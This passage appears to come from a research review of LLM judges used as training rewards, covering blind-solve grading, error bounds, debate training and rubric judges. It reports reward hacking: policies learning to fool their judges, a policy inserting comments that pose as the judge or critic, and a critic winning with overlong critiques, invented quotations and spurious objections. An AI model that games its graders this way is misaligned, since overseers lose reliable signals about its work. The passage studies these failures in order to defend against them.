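| Commit first | Yes | A match with the judge's own answer | 1.2% |
| Blind solve | No | A match with the judge's own answer | 1.0% |

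The blind-solve figure comes from the full test set of 1,319 questions and the others from a subset of 128. The blind-solving judge accepted 97% of right answers, so general strictness does not explain the low rates. Committing to an answer before grading also worked for a Llama-3.1-8B judge, whose false-positive rate was 3.5%.

Zhou then used the blind-solve verdict as the training reward. Over three seeds, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, so its true false-positive rate is probably below 1%. The reward prevented inflation, but the policy's accuracy at arithmetic stayed about the same.

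With a Gemma-3-12B policy and Qwen3-4B as the blind solver, the false-positive rate was about 0.5% in all three seeds. Zhou also had the Qwen judge grade wrong answers from two of the three Gemma policies that had learned to fool their own judge. It accepted 0.5% and 1.0% of them when it solved the problems blind, and 62% and 64% when it graded normally.

Zhou concludes that seeing an answer biases the judge towards it unless the judge has already committed to its own. But the two procedures also differ in how much the judge can write before grading. The ordinary prompt already told the judge to solve the problem independently, but the judge could write only 256 tokens and had to return only scores and a short explanation. The blind solver in the Gemma experiment could reason for up to 2,048 tokens, so some of the improvement may come from having more tokens to do the arithmetic. Letting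 the ordinary judge reason for up to 2,048 tokens before its verdict would show how much of the improvement this explains.

### The bound from solving accuracy

Suppose the policy gives an answer $A$ and the judge accepts it only if its own answer $S$ is the same. If $A$ is wrong and the judge accepts it, then $S$ must be wrong too. Hence

$$\text{FPR} = P(S = A \mid A \text{ wrong}) \leq P(S \text{ wrong} \mid A \text{ wrong}) = 1 - s$$

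where $s$ is the judge's solving accuracy on the problems that the policy got wrong. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of Zhou's problems when it could reason, which gives a bound of about 7%.

That 93% is the judge's accuracy on all the problems, which can be much higher than $s$. If the judge and policy each solve 90 of 100 problems and fail the same ten, using the judge's overall accuracy in place of $s$ gives a bound of 10% on the false-positive rate. But the judge solves none of the problems that the policy fails, so $s$ is zero and the actual bound is 100%. A shared base model makes this kind of overlap more likely.

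The distinction made little difference in Zhou's experiment because the policy failed about 80% of the problems. Even if all the judge's failures were among them, $s$ would be about 91%. The policy and the blind solver were the same model, but the policy answered without reasoning and was much less accurate, so the judge would not repeat most of its mistakes. A policy that reasons as well as its judge would be a harder test, and Zhou acknowledges that strongly correlated errors would weaken the protection.

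Zhou also uses the bound to detect judges that don't solve problems independently. The recompute judge's false-positive rate of 71.9% is far above the 7% bound, so it can't have been solving the problems at its usual accuracy and accepting only answers that matched its own. The policy's answer may have influenced the judge's calculation, but a judge that skipped the calculation could also exceed the bound.

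### When judge and policy reach the same wrong answer

Withholding the policy's answer prevents it from influencing the judge, but two copies of a model can still make the same mistake separately. If $c$ is the probability that the judge's answer matches the policy's when both are wrong, then

$$\text{FPR} = (1-s)\,c$$

If a policy fails 100 problems and its judge solves 60 of them, the judge rejects the policy's answers to those 60. The judge is also wrong on the other 40, and it accepts the policy's answer only if both gave the same wrong answer. If their answers match on 10% of these 40 problems, the judge accepts 4 of the 100 wrong answers, a false-positive rate of 4%. If they match on 80%, the rate is 32%. The rate cannot exceed 40%, because the judge fails only 40 of the 100 problems.

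Measured values of $c$ for a model compared with itself cover nearly this whole range. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) sampled eight answers per question from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, with reasoning on and off, and calculated how often two wrong answers to the same question agreed.

| Type of question | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
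| Open-ended mathematics (three benchmarks) | 0.10–0.38 | 0.19–0.59 |
| Four-option science questions | 0.61–0.65 | 0.74–0.77 |
| Ten-option questions from many subjects | 0.59–0.60 | 0.75–0.77 |

Wrong answers agreed more often with reasoning in all ten comparisons across model sizes and benchmarks. So reasoning helps a blind-solving judge by raising $s$, but may partly offset this gain by raising $c$. However, Althoubi only compared samples from the same mode, so these values don't describe Zhou's pairing of a judge that reasons with a policy that doesn't.

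A judge from another family would probably lower $c$, though not to chance. Kim and colleagues' leaderboard figure for different models is 42%, on mostly ten-option questions. With $s$ at 60%, the false-positive rate would then be 17%, compared with 24–31% for Althoubi's ten-option figures. The comparison is rough because the leaderboard models are older and many are weaker. An unrelated judge might also solve more of the problems that the policy fails, which would lower the rate further.

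Training can raise $c$ because blind solving rewards the policy for matching the judge, so the policy can learn the judge's mistakes along with its right answers. If the policy copied the judge on every question, the judge would accept all of the policy's remaining mistakes. The bound would still hold, but only because $s$ would be zero on those questions. The judge's overall error rate gives a firmer limit, since a wrong answer can pass only if the judge is also wrong. With a judge that solves 93% of the problems, at most 7% of all answers can be both wrong and accepted.

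### How much harm the remaining errors do

When the judge is a frozen copy of the policy, blind solving rewards the policy for agreeing with its own earlier answers, much as voting does. Research on voting therefore gives some idea of how the remaining errors would affect training. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the most common answer is wrong much more often on harder benchmarks. In a run with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, *TRUER* (2026) found that 82% of the reward errors late in training were rewards for wrong answers.

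In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue that such errors can be frequent but do little harm. A training step combines the updates from many questions, and at typical batch sizes a question's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the policy's answer to it. If each wrong label pushes the weights in a different direction, those updates largely cancel, while the updates from correct labels add up. On five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the expected update from majority voting pointed in the same direction as the one from correct answers, within the margin of error.

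Randomly flipping up to 30% of the correct labels didn't change that direction either. But it did change when Wilson and colleagues flipped the same share using a single rule that reversed the labels of the longest right answers and the shortest wrong ones.

This suggests another advantage of blind solving. An ordinary judge that favours a clean layout makes a similar error on every question, so its errors add up. A blind solver's errors are mostly wrong answers to particular questions and should cancel more easily. But Wilson and colleagues didn't test a blind-solving judge, and they expect the cancellation to fail for widely held misconceptions and for questions that training repeats many times. Their run with correct answers also ended ahead of their run with voting, and in Tan and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, voting ended 36 points behind.

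### A judge that cannot solve the problem

In Zhou's best-of-16 programming experiment, the weakest judge did slightly worse when it committed to its own answer before grading. The table shows the judge-truth gap for the programs each Qwen3 judge selected from the same pool.

| Judge | Ordinary grading | Commit first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59 points | 64 points |
| Qwen3-4B | not reported | 31 points |
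| Qwen3-8B | 38 points | 23 points |
| Qwen3-14B | not reported | 23 points |

Most of the 1.7-billion-parameter judge's own solutions were wrong, so it was usually comparing the programs with a wrong reference. Requiring it to write a complete, runnable program first didn't help, and the gap was then 66 points. Krumdick and colleagues found that GPT-4o also graded worse when it used its own wrong answer as the reference.

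The solving-accuracy bound doesn't strictly apply here. The judge sketched an algorithm before grading, but two correct programs can look quite different, so it still had to decide whether the policy's program was right. This may be why even the larger judges had a gap of 23 points.

When the grade depends on whether the policy's answer matches the judge's own, a weak judge rejects every right answer to a question it gets wrong. Blind solving is therefore poorly suited to training a policy to answer questions its judge can't.

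### Debate before a weaker judge

Debate is meant to avoid this problem by having the policy help the judge find mistakes. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tested it on competition-style mathematics. One Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy solved each problem as "Alice" and criticised the solution as "Bob". A frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judge read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems by itself. The policy started slightly below that but soon exceeded it.

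In the baseline, the judge saw only Alice's solution. Kenton and colleagues found that the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth (the Matthews coefficient, or phi) fell steadily in the baseline but stayed stable for much longer with debate. The baseline policy learned to insert comments posing as the judge's or Bob's, and about 90% of its answers contained them 30% of the way through training. The baseline judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 over the run, while the judge with debate continued to check the solution step by step.

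| Reward | Highest validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge sees only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge sees the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on correct answers. It also kept accuracy near its peak, while the baseline's accuracy declined. This stability matters when a developer has no correct answers to use in choosing the best checkpoint.

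The debate runs may have been more stable partly because the policy learned more slowly. They used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the policy to write solutions. Running the baseline at the same lower rate would help separate this from the effect of the critiques. The accuracy figures also combine three baseline runs and four debate runs with different prompts and word limits, so they don't measure the effect of one fixed set-up.

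Debate can create a new way to exploit the judge. When critiques had no length limit, Bob won on almost every problem by writing long ones. Kenton and colleagues consider this the default outcome and prevented it with limits of 50 to 150 words. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. When the DeepMind team weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to under 50 words, Bob began to invent quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable and raised accuracy.

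Both debaters use the same weights, so Bob might miss Alice's mistakes. But the policy can learn to detect many errors made by a closely related model. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used correct labels to train Bob to classify a frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash model's solutions as right or wrong, and Bob became reasonably good at it. When Bob instead earned reward for convincing the judge of the truth, Bob improved only slowly. All the judges came from the Gemini family, so the experiment can't show whether debate works better or worse with a related judge.

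### Tasks without one checkable answer

Commit-first and blind-solve verdicts need an answer that a program can match. Even short factual answers can be hard to match, as they were with Yue and Vance's answer key on NQ-open. Essays and medical advice have no single correct wording, so two good answers may have little in common. The nearest equivalent for such tasks is for the judge to commit to a rubric (a list of criteria) before it reads the policy's answer, which Zhou leaves to future work.

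*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) gives some reason for caution about judges that write their own rubrics. Lin had GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 grade answers to open-ended exam questions. On twelve of the questions, Lin removed parts of the grading guidance and measured how closely the judges' scores agreed, where 1 means that the judges are interchangeable. Agreement was 0.88 with the full rubric and 0.89 with only the official answer. With neither, it fell to 0.63, and scores rose by 7 points out of 100. In this test, almost all of the benefit came from the official answer, which a judge writing its own rubric lacks.

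Fixing the criteria before training also doesn't prevent the judge from misapplying them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. At regular intervals, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 rechecked the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share that the panel unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65% for medicine and from 63% to 75% for science. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

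Using the stronger judge did not fix the rubric's omissions. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy's answers, but judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained policy's answers covered more of the rubric's points but were less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model from the policy's family, as a possible judge of the untrained policy's answers. It marked 37% of the medical criteria as met when the panel's majority disagreed, compared with 10% for GPT-4o-mini. The test didn't include a policy from another family, so the difference could reflect general leniency rather than the shared family.

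Human annotators for *RubricBench* (2026) wrote two to ten yes-or-no checks from the instruction, without seeing any responses. But *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) warns that a model rewarded for meeting its own rubric could write a few trivial criteria. In *EvoRubric* (2026), one policy writes both answers and criteria, and a frozen copy of the initial policy screens the criteria. That copy may overlook the same omissions as the policy. A rubric can also reward the wrong thing from the start, as in an example from *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) that scores an unsupported inference above an answer faithful to the evidence.

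*RARE* (2026) notes that fixed rubric criteria can stop distinguishing between answers as the policy changes, so it replaces them with new ones based on differences between the policy's recent answers. But the new criteria then depend on the text that the judge is about to grade. To measure how much this harms the policy, one could have the same judge write one rubric before reading any answers and another afterwards, train a policy with each, and have human experts grade both policies' answers.
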